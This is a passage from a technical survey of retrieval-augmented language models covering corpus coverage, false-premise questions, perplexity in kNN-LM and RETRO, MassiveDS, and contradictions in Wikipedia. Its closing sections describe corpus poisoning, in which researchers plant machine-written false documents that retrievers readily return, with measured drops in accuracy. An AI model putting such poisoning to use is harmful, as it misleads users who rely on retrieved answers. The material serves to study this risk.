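Joren and colleagues combine a sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. When the system answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions, Gemini's answers were over five points more accurate with both signals than with confidence alone. Adding the label gave no benefit for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model was usually wrong anyway. Developers can also train a model to abstain, but this method leaves the model unchanged.

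### Questions with a false premise

Some questions have no correct answer in any corpus because they assume something untrue. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, generated 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and used the web pages cited there as the corpus. They made the premise of 200 questions false by changing a name, date, country or quantity. For these questions, the retriever succeeded if it returned the pages with the true fact, which a model could use to detect the false premise. The prompt explicitly allowed the reply "False premise question".

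Do and colleagues separated the false premises that each model could identify without retrieval from those it could not. The table gives the percentage that the model identified after retrieving text.

| Model | Identified alone, retrieval failed | Identified alone, retrieval succeeded | Missed alone, retrieval failed | Missed alone, retrieval succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.2 | 85.2 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
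| GPT-5 mini | 42.9 | 55.6 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.4 | 35.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 52.6 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 14.3 | 0 | 5.8 |

They conclude from the first two columns that failed retrieval can help. A model can easily ignore plainly useless passages and rely on what it knows, whereas relevant passages prompt it to answer.

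The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three of the eight models show the opposite pattern, and DeepSeek-R1 shows almost no difference. GPT-4.1's jump from 0 to 100 is based on about two questions, because it identified only 1% of the 200 false premises without retrieval. Llama-4-Scout tends to call any question a false-premise question, so its scores are hard to interpret. Successful retrieval helped six of the eight models identify false premises they had missed on their own. GPT-5 identified 50.5% of all the false premises with retrieval, compared with 24% without it.

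Across the whole benchmark, models declined to answer more often when the retriever had missed some of the evidence. GPT-4.1 mini declined 26.3% of questions in that case, but only 1.9% when the retriever had found all the evidence. The share of wrong answers also rose for six of the eight models, from 26.3% to 35.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, although Do and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy from failed retrieval does not come from more invented answers. When more documents were retrieved, the two models tested this way declined less often and so gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

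By design, this corpus contained the evidence for every question, so these errors came from retrieval rather than gaps in the corpus. A reader model that receives only the retrieved passages is in much the same position whether the evidence is missing from the corpus or was not retrieved.

### Reader errors that resemble gaps

A model can fail to answer a question even when the retrieved passages contain the answer, and such failures can be mistaken for gaps in the corpus. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave small models passages containing a reference answer to questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On questions that a model had failed to answer without passages, the exact match score was 14.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 10.0% for one with 1.5 billion and zero for one with 360 million.

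About a quarter of the largest model's failures were refusals. A model with 3 billion parameters replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name. A developer reading only the output would conclude that the corpus lacked the fact.

The failure rate overstates how badly these models read. Pandey chose passages by searching for the answer's text, so some mention the answer without supporting it. Exact-match scoring also rejected correct answers given in long sentences, and counting these would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly larger models, using human-annotated passages and looser marking, and these models did far better. However, their test included questions the models could already answer.

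The study also found that adding passages made the same model fail on questions it had answered correctly without them. It failed on 41.6% of these questions when given a passage containing the answer, and on 51.2% when given ordinary search results. A drop in accuracy after adding retrieval is therefore weak evidence that the corpus lacks the answer, at least for small models.

### Omissions in medical records

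Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that omissions will matter more than inventions in AI tools that summarise patient records or answer questions about them. The article is a perspective piece and reports no experiment. They reason that a doctor can check an invented diagnosis by following a link to the clinical note it supposedly came from, but has no link to follow for a diagnosis missing from the summary. To check fully for omissions, the doctor would have to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

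They add that nobody can know exactly what share of the relevant facts a system finds in a very large record, because nobody has labelled the whole record. In an ongoing interview study by Roberts, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised concerns about invented statements. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked, and all then agreed that omissions were a significant concern. The article's authors know of no large study of the effect of omissions in clinical tools.

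Evidence from general question answering supports part of the argument. In *IRB*, GPT-5 answered 82.7% of questions correctly when the retriever found all the evidence and 55.4% when it did not. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of GPT-4.1's wrong answers came from failing to find the evidence. But models can also misread the evidence they have. In Joren and colleagues' human-labelled test, they gave wrong answers to 3% to 25% of questions with sufficient context. None of these studies used patient records or compared the harm caused by omissions with the harm caused by inventions.

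Roberts and colleagues are concerned with facts that are in the record but that the tool fails to retrieve or report. A coverage gap, such as a test result that another hospital never sent, would be harder still to notice, because even reading the whole record would not reveal it. A sufficiency check offers less protection here than in question answering, because a summary has no single answer that a reader would notice was missing. Joren and colleagues also say that their analysis does not cover summarisation.

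### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, an evaluator needs questions from outside the corpus. For each question, the evaluator lists the facts that a complete answer requires, which *CoverageBench* (2026) and other work on search evaluation call nuggets. The question about Bong has two, the director's name and the birth year. The evaluator then searches the corpus for each fact and records whether any passage supports it.

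Searching the corpus is the difficult part. Commercial indexes can hold 100 million passages or more and change continuously, so, as *Re:CAP* (2026) notes, measuring what share of the relevant passages a retriever finds is impractical. The usual compromise is pooling, in which evaluators run several search systems and people judge only the top results from each. Finding a supporting passage in the pool proves that the corpus covers the fact, but finding none doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because every system may have missed the same passage.

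In a hypothetical example, an evaluator takes 200 questions from users. Pooled search finds complete evidence for 150, so the corpus covers at least 75% of the questions. The live system's retriever returns complete evidence for 120 of those 150, so the other 30 are retrieval errors. The remaining 50 questions may be gaps in the corpus, and the evaluator can settle some of them by asking someone who knows the documents.

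Counting a question as covered whenever a document mentions both its subject and its answer overestimates coverage. When Kandpal and colleagues inspected 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Published "coverage" scores can also mislead. *Re:CAP* uses "retrieval coverage" for the share of relevant material in the corpus that the retriever finds, so a system can score perfectly even if the corpus lacks half the facts its users need.

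Most public benchmarks cannot show how often a real corpus lacks what its users ask about. The questions in HotpotQA, for example, came from Wikipedia paragraphs, so a system that searches Wikipedia is almost guaranteed to have the answer available. Researchers often remove the remaining gaps by filtering the questions. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions without relevant documents, and Joren and colleagues used the "answerable" part of MuSiQue and excluded FreshQA's false-premise questions. Such tests can still show how reader models behave when retrieval falls short.

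Shrinking a corpus removes the answers to some questions. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia and found a passage containing the answer's text for 756 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, including passages that mention the answer only incidentally. No search method returned the answer to any of 500 PopQA questions in its top 20 results. Pandey attributes this to the small corpus's poor coverage of rare subjects. However, a score of exactly zero is suspicious because some PopQA answers are country names, which appear in a great many passages. A fault in the matching may explain part of the result.

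## How the corpus affects the prediction of text

A language model can also use a corpus when it predicts running text. The retriever receives the text so far instead of a question, and the model uses the retrieved text to predict the next token. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts all the tokens of the test text, so it reflects phrasing and punctuation as well as facts. A corpus can therefore lower perplexity without making the model's statements more accurate.

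### Three designs

The simplest design puts a retrieved passage at the start of the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, write the probability of a text of *n* tokens as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(x_i \mid [\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{C}}(x_{<i});\, x_{<i}]\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the token to predict, *x*₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before it, θ are the model's weights, and 𝓡 is the passage the retriever returns from the corpus 𝒞 for that text. The square brackets mean that the passage and the text are joined. Searching at every token would be slow, so the researchers searched every four tokens and used the last 32 tokens as the query.

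One test of retrieval used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the test articles removed from the retrieval corpus. Retrieval lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on Wikipedia, from 20.0 to 16.6. It lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-33B, a larger model that had trained on Wikipedia, only from 6.3 to 6.1.

RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, changes the language model's architecture. It divides text into chunks, typically of 64 tokens. For each chunk, the retriever finds similar chunks in the corpus and returns each one with the chunk that followed it. An encoder turns these passages into vectors, and cross-attention layers added to the language model combine the vectors with the model's internal state as it predicts the next chunk.

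The kNN-LM of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, retrieves single tokens. The researchers first run the language model over the whole corpus. For every token, they store a vector representing the text before it, along with the token itself. To predict a new token, the system finds the *k* stored vectors nearest to the vector for the current text (they used 1,024) and looks up which tokens followed. Nearer neighbours count for more, and a token that followed none of them gets a probability of zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

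$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers tune on separate text. On WikiText-103, the best value was 0.25, and perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 even though the corpus contained only text that the model had already trained on. The neighbours matter more when the model was not trained on the kind of text it is predicting. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a corpus of books and a best λ of 0.65.

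### How far a wrong continuation can shift a prediction

Suppose the corpus contains several copies of a sentence that ends with the wrong name. In the invented example below, the model gives the correct name a higher probability, but most of the retrieved neighbours continue with the wrong one.

| Source of the prediction | True token | False token |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |
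| Neighbours alone | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.555 |

With λ = 0.25, the true token's probability is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.475, which keeps it ahead of the false token. Wrong neighbours can reduce the true token's probability by at most a quarter of the model's original value, because the model's own prediction has three quarters of the weight. With λ = 0.65, the same neighbours put the false token ahead.

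The limit that λ sets on the neighbours' influence protects least where the model is unsure. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.3 and the false one 0.1, and every neighbour continues with the false one, a λ of 0.25 produces 0.225 for the true token and 0.325 for the false one. Errors in the corpus are therefore more likely to change predictions about rare facts, where the model is less sure, than about common ones.

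*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) illustrates how much the mixture depends on the language model's share. The neighbours' distribution alone had infinite perplexity, meaning it gave at least one actual token a probability of zero. Mixing it with a language model gave a perplexity of about 19.1, compared with 21.75 for the model alone.

Some systems choose λ separately for each token, which removes the fixed limit. *Towards Robust k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation* (2022) warns that such a system may give a large weight to wrong neighbours, and reports that translation models of this type are sensitive to the quality of their stored examples.

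There is no comparable limit on how much a passage in the prompt can change the prediction. The model processes the passage and the text together, so a false sentence could lower the true token's probability from 0.6 to 0.01 or leave it unchanged. RETRO has no fixed limit either, because its retrieved chunks affect the network's internal computation. For both designs, only experiments can show how often a model repeats a falsehood from the corpus, and most such experiments are on question answering.

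### MassiveDS

Most early studies used a corpus of a few billion tokens, usually Wikipedia. For *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens from eight domains. General web text makes up about 83% of it. The rest is scientific papers, code, encyclopedias, books, question-and-answer forums, mathematics and biomedical articles.

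The researchers split the corpus into passages of up to 256 words and put the three best results in the prompt. To measure perplexity, they took stretches of 1,024 tokens, used the first half as both context and query, and scored the model on the second half. These stretches came from web text in RedPajama, a large collection of training data, and from papers in S2ORC. They also tested question answering on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), medical exam questions (MedQA) and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU).

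The table gives results for Llama-2 7B with the full corpus and with nine of its sources used alone. Scores on the four question sets are percentages.

| Corpus | Web perplexity | Papers perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 7.18 | 64.1 | 26.6 | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| GitHub (code) | 3.95 | 7.11 | 64.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| PubMed (biomedical) | 4.06 | 7.05 | 64.5 | 26.7 | 37.8 | 46.8 |
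| arXiv papers | 3.87 | 6.64 | 62.3 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| peS2o (papers) | 4.08 | 6.71 | 65.6 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 47.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 4.01 | 7.08 | 64.7 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics | 4.08 | 7.10 | 65.5 | 26.4 | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| Books | 4.01 | 7.14 | 70.5 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 4.06 | 7.08 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, later copy | 3.99 | 7.11 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
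| All of MassiveDS | 3.50 | 6.57 | 77.0 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 49.3 |

Code or biomedical articles alone barely changed the Natural Questions score, while the 2018 copy of Wikipedia raised it by eight points. Yet code lowered web perplexity more than Wikipedia did. arXiv papers gave the lowest perplexity of any single source on both test texts but lowered the TriviaQA score. RedPajama includes code and arXiv papers, which probably explains their effect on web perplexity. A low perplexity therefore shows that the corpus resembles the test text, but is little evidence of whether it contains the facts people ask for.

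On Natural Questions, the full corpus only matched the 2018 Wikipedia copy, which Shao and colleagues call exactly the right corpus for the test because annotators took the answers from Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. Adding more than a trillion tokens of other text, much of it from the open web, did not lower the score, probably in part because the retriever favoured relevant domains. It drew more on Wikipedia and web text for Natural Questions, and more on scientific papers for MedQA. Equal scores show only the net effect, so some of the added text may have lowered accuracy while other text raised it.

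To study the effect of corpus size, the researchers sampled between 1% and 100% of the corpus. Building a separate index for every sample would have taken too much computation, so they retrieved 1,000 passages per query once and sampled from those. Perplexity fell as the corpus grew, with no sign of levelling off. With the full corpus, Llama-2 7B had a lower perplexity than Llama-2 13B without retrieval. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the smaller model needed a corpus of fewer than 100 billion tokens to outperform the larger one.

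Scores on MedQA and MMLU improved less, which Shao and colleagues attribute to harder reasoning and a lack of suitable sources such as textbooks. Retrieval errors also limited the question-answering scores. When the researchers reordered the retrieved passages with a scorer that was given the correct answer, scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were much higher than with an ordinary reranker.

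### Duplicates, short fragments and quality filters

Shao and colleagues also varied how they cleaned the corpus. Removing near-duplicates barely changed perplexity. Removing them mattered more on Natural Questions as the corpus grew, because copies of one passage can fill the three places in the prompt and leave no room for other evidence.

Another problem was that some top results were very short passages that shared words with the question but did not answer it. For the question "when did the eagles win last super bowl?" the top result was "Eagles won the Super Bowl." For a question about the first wife on the television series *Sister Wives*, it was "first wife?" Removing passages of fewer than 13 words significantly improved the Natural Questions score when the corpus was large.

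Quality filters had little effect. The researchers removed documents with too few words, an uncertain language or long runs of punctuation, but their sources had already gone through similar filtering. None of these filters checks whether a statement is true, so the result does not show how removing false text would affect prediction.

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, had more success with stricter selection. Their corpus, CompactDS, contains 380 billion words. They cut its general web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion, partly with a classifier that scores educational value, and added sources such as textbooks, academic papers and mathematics. The index needs 456 gigabytes of memory, compared with the more than 12 terabytes they report for MassiveDS.

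Lyu and colleagues tested a mix of sources on exam-style questions and did not report perplexity. With ten retrieved passages, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.3 to 55.1. The gain was largest on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the score rose from 39.8 to 53.1. Used alone, code and PubMed again added almost nothing, with an average of 48.4 each. Mathematics was the best single source, at 51.6. Removing even the weakest sources from the mix lowered performance, so a source that is nearly useless alone can still fill gaps left by the others.

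### Copied wording

A corpus can lower perplexity simply because it contains the test text, or something close to it. Researchers try to prevent this by decontamination, which means removing passages that overlap with the test text. In their perplexity tests, Shao and colleagues by default removed a passage if it shared 32 consecutive tokens with the text to predict, or if at least 80% of the 13-word sequences in the two texts combined appeared in both.

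They compared this rule with no decontamination and with a much stricter rule that removed any passage sharing eight consecutive words with the test text. Perplexity was lower when they removed less, and they conclude that the benefit of retrieval comes primarily from shared wording. But retrieval still helped under the strictest rule, which they take as evidence that passages similar in meaning can help without much shared wording. Decontamination made little difference to results on Natural Questions.

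Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) give reason to doubt that evidence in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and compared its loss, the negative log probability that is averaged to compute perplexity, with retrieval switched on and off. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, 42% on code and only 3% on Wikipedia.

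They then grouped the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with the one to predict, also appeared in a retrieved chunk. For tokens with no overlap, retrieval slightly increased the total loss. Almost all of the gain came from overlapping tokens, and even short overlaps had a large effect. With five overlapping tokens, the loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens without overlap.

Borgeaud and colleagues took gains on chunks sharing no more than eight consecutive tokens as a sign that RETRO does more than copy. The results of Norlund and colleagues weaken that argument and, for the same reason, the strictest test on MassiveDS, which still allows overlaps of up to seven words. However, their replication used only about 2.5% as much data as the original, and the version with retrieval switched off had been trained with retrieval on.

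A model that copies from a retrieved passage may still be using facts in it. If the next word is "Vizcarra" and a retrieved passage names Vizcarra as president of Peru, a correct prediction counts as overlap. The method cannot distinguish this from copying a stock phrase. A false passage could cause harm because a model that relies on copying can copy a wrong name in the same way.

The kNN-LM shows a similar dependence. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, rebuilt its index without long word sequences that also occurred in the test text. Perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 16.12 to 18.05, which erased about three quarters of the gain that Khandelwal and colleagues had reported. On PG-19, a collection of books, perplexity hardly changed because few long sequences overlapped with the test text.

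Choosing passages by shared words also works well. Ram and colleagues found that BM25, which matches words, gave lower perplexity than three neural retrievers. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that RETRO's gain is more closely related to the number of shared tokens than to vector similarity.

Passages written by a language model often improve question answering, but they make text prediction worse. In *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025), retrieved text lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 20.0 to 16.56, but generated text raised it to 24.91. A generated passage may state a useful fact clearly while sharing little wording with the article the model must predict.

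Retrieval may improve average prediction without improving the prediction of rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested, from selected examples, that the kNN-LM helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), using a version of WikiText-103 with more rare tokens. The kNN-LM improved overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but for tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the corpus, such as "FreeBSD", the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the model alone. The retrieved neighbours usually did not include the rare token, so mixing them in made the prediction worse.

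Retrieval did not clearly improve generated text either. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), human evaluators compared continuations and found serious errors at similar rates with and without retrieval. In one kNN-LM continuation, for example, the northbound side of a US highway curved both northeast and northwest.

### Models that keep their facts in the corpus

The systems above add a corpus to a model that also stores facts in its weights. A limited-memory language model is trained from the start to rely on the corpus for most facts. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used small models to mark the factual phrases in their training text, such as names and dates. They then trained the language model without scoring its predictions of those phrases, so the training did little to make it memorise them.

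The marked phrases go into an external store. When the finished model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the system uses the model's internal state at that point as the search vector. The system inserts the nearest stored phrase into the text, and the model continues from there. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries.

On 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter version had a perplexity of 10.5, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model of the same size and training data. The articles mostly repeat facts from the main Wikipedia in different words, and the store returns only short phrases, so the improvement cannot come from copying long passages. The 10.5 figure leaves out the penalty for having to produce the marker at the right moment, but a pessimistic version of the score that includes this penalty ranks the models the same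 way.

The researchers also tested the model with its store switched off. The table shows percentages on TriviaQA, rare-subject questions from PopQA, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and sentence completions from T-REx.

| Model with 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 |
| Co-LMLM with its store | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 |
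| Co-LMLM without its store | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 |

The drop shows how much the model depends on the store. This dependence makes facts easy to remove, since deleting an entry requires no retraining. But the model also has less parametric knowledge to outweigh a false entry. Each stored phrase is copied exactly from a source document, including any false dates.

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from a version of the model trained on more web text, and 45 were wrong. For 32 of the wrong answers, the model searched at the right point but retrieved nothing that contained the answer. For 12, it did not search for the fact the question asked about. For the remaining one, it retrieved the answer but did not state it.

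Some of the 32 wrong retrievals do not count as retrieval errors. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved and named Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the reference answer was Jonathan Kellerman. In other cases, the fact may have been missing from the store because the source documents lacked it or the annotation models had not marked it, but the researchers could not always check this. On a sample of 25 Wikipedia documents, the annotation models missed only 19 of 723 facts, but only 76.1% of their annotations were fully correct.

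Making the model search before every answer fixed 6 of the 12 cases in which it had not searched for the right fact. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, the same change corrected 101 wrong answers and made 63 correct answers wrong.

There was only one case of misuse, which suggests that the model nearly always repeats what it retrieves. It would probably repeat a false entry too, but the study did not test this by adding false entries to the corpus.

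### Why perplexity barely registers a false fact

No published study appears to have put false text into a corpus and measured the change in perplexity. Of the two closest, *Why So Gullible?* (2023) used GPT-4 to rewrite retrieved documents so that they supported false answers, but scored the results by exact match. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) instead gave a model relevant evidence and treated high perplexity on a claim as a sign that the claim was false.

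Such a study would have difficulty finding an effect, because perplexity averages over every token. If a false passage lowers the probability of one correct token from *p* to *p′* in a test text of *N* tokens, the new perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}' = \mathrm{PPL}\cdot\left(\frac{p}{p'}\right)^{1/N}$$

A text of 10,000 tokens might have a perplexity of 3.50, the figure for web text with MassiveDS. If a false passage in the prompt lowers the probability of a correct name from 0.6 to 0.01, the model will almost certainly write something else, but perplexity rises only to 3.5014. In the kNN-LM example with λ = 0.25, where the probability fell only to 0.475, perplexity would rise to 3.5001. False passages would have to reduce the probability of about 380 of the 10,000 tokens, or one in 26, by the same factor as in the first example to cancel the benefit of MassiveDS and return perplexity to 4.09.

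A false passage can improve the score. If the retriever returns a near-copy of the test article with one name changed, the copy makes hundreds of ordinary words easier to predict and one name much harder. Over the 512 tokens that Shao and colleagues scored at a time, MassiveDS reduces loss on average by nearly 20 times as much as that one name adds. Perplexity also measures how well the model predicts the test text, whether or not the text is true, so if the corpus and the test article contain the same mistake, retrieving it lowers perplexity.

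A more sensitive test would score only the tokens that carry the fact, or compare a true continuation with false ones. Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark that Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, compares continuations and counts the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Running it once with a clean corpus and once with a falsified one would show how many choices the false text changes. Each prompt would need several versions, because GPT-NeoX-20B changed its choice on 42% of the questions when only the prompt's structure changed.

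## How often false statements are in the corpus and get retrieved

A false statement can reach the reader only if a passage in the corpus makes it and the retriever returns that passage. Researchers can test retrieval by planting a false passage and checking whether the retriever returns it. Measuring how often the corpus contains false statements is harder, because someone has to search a large body of text for unmarked errors. One systematic attempt covers English Wikipedia, the corpus used in many of the experiments described above.

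### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in Wikipedia that conflict with other passages in it. They split articles into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim. They then ran CLAIRE, a language-model agent meant to help Wikipedia's editors. For each fact, CLAIRE searches for related passages, checks whether any of them conflicts with the fact, and searches again using what it has found, for up to ten steps. It can also check whether two passages are about different people with the same name. It then gives the fact a score between 0 and 1, so that a human reviewer can decide which facts to look at first.

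The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as possibly contradicted by Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of these. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. This range corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across Wikipedia.

Semnani and colleagues treat 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. They also tested it on WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people had labelled as contradicted or consistent. In pairs of one contradicted and one consistent fact, CLAIRE gave the contradicted fact the higher score 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is harder than checking random facts because the researchers kept only facts that a simpler system had flagged as suspicious.

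In one WikiCollide example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which makes him 34. Other contradictions appear only when someone combines several passages. One article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A second passage traces the sentence to a seal impression from a tomb, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

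The researchers sorted the 331 contradicted facts in WikiCollide by type:

| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Direct or implied logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or the order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
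| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

The two kinds of numerical discrepancy together make up 54.7%. These shares may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole, since the facts all passed the filter for suspicious facts and come from about 50,000 articles that editors have singled out as important.

In the paper's breakdown of the random sample by subject, history has the highest rate (17.7%), followed by everyday life (16.9%), society and social sciences (14.3%), technology (9.4%) and mathematics (5.6%). These rates must include unconfirmed contradictions, because all five are above the overall confirmed rate of 3.3%. An appendix describes them as covering "potentially inconsistent claims", so they probably count what CLAIRE flagged before anyone checked it. With only 44 flagged facts across all subjects, even the ranking is rough. Semnani and colleagues suggest that narrative subjects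 are more prone to error than quantitative ones, but they also found that the most common error in history articles is numerical.

Contradictions in Wikipedia carry over into the tests that researchers build from it. Each question in AmbigQA, a question set, was meant to have a single answer. Semnani and colleagues turned the questions and answers into statements and found that Wikipedia contradicts 4.0% of them. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set, Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. One of these claims concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to the year of his birth. A system that retrieved only the table would reject the claim. In other cases the benchmark's own answer may be wrong, and a system that retrieves the correct passage then loses a point.

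### Why a contradiction rate is not a falsehood rate

Many of the facts in the 3.3% are true. When two passages disagree about a date, at least one is wrong, but a random sample can draw either. If the sample had included the correct date of 1515, it would have counted as contradicted because of the mistake in the table. If every contradiction set one true fact against one false one, and the sample was equally likely to draw either, about half of the 3.3% would be false. Some contradictions may involve no falsehood, since about a tenth of those in WikiCollide come from different definitions of a term.

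The count misses other falsehoods because CLAIRE can detect an error only if another passage conflicts with it. It would miss a wrong birthplace in the only article about a minor politician, or an error that appears in several articles if none of them has the correct version. The share of false facts in Wikipedia could therefore be lower or higher than 3.3%, and measuring it would require checking facts against sources outside Wikipedia. Errors that no other passage contradicts are also more dangerous for a retrieval system, because the retriever has no correct passage to return alongside them.

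### One machine-written document per question

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) measures how adding falsehoods to a corpus affects answers. The researchers paired 1,500 questions from Natural Questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news with 3.3 million news passages. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one document, which the researchers split into passages and added to the corpus.

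In the accidental condition, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a background document that would help answer the question, so any falsehoods were the model's own mistakes. One question asked for the lowest COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that Anthony Fauci would have accepted in June 2020. GPT-3.5 wrote 50%, but the correct answer was 70%. In three deliberate conditions, the document supported a false answer chosen in advance.

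The researchers tested four systems, each combining one of two retrievers with one of two readers. The table gives exact match scores for the system that did best on the Wikipedia questions. That system combined a neural retriever called DPR with a trained reader called FiD.

| Documents added to the corpus | Wikipedia questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 23.6 |
| Accidental falsehoods | 47.4 | 20.1 |
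| Deliberate falsehoods, least harmful condition | 42.8 | 19.3 |
| Deliberate falsehoods, most harmful condition | 30.5 | 11.7 |

In relative terms, the accidental documents cut this system's score by 5% on the Wikipedia questions and 15% on the news questions. Deliberate falsehoods cut scores by 14% to 87% across the four systems. On the news questions, the accidental documents did more damage to the system that scored best with a clean corpus, BM25 with GPT-3.5 as the reader. They cut its score by 39%, from 32.6 to 19.8. They did not lower its score on the Wikipedia questions.

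### Share of the corpus and exposure

The accidental documents added about 4,100 passages to the Wikipedia corpus (0.02% of it) and about 4,500 to the news corpus (0.14%). If a retriever picked ten Wikipedia passages at random, the chance of getting at least one added passage would be about 10 × 4,100 / 21,000,000, or 0.2%. DPR's top ten passages included at least one for 63% of the questions, and its top 100 did for 93%.

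The difference arises because a retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question. Almost all of the 21 million passages are about other subjects, so an added passage has to outrank only the few on the same subject. A document about Fauci's hopes for a vaccine, for example, is an excellent match for one question, though useless for most others. Doubling the corpus with text on unrelated subjects would halve the document's share of the corpus but hardly change how often the retriever returns it.

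Exposure is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{false passage on the question exists}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{it exists})$$

In the deliberate conditions, Pan and colleagues wrote a false document for every question, so the corpus was certain to contain one. Their results show that a single false document is often enough to change an answer and that the size of the corpus offers little protection. They do not show how often an ordinary corpus contains such a document. Ordinary errors are not written to match particular questions, and many concern things nobody will ask about. Other subjects, such as popular myths or the targets of propaganda sites, may each have many false passages.

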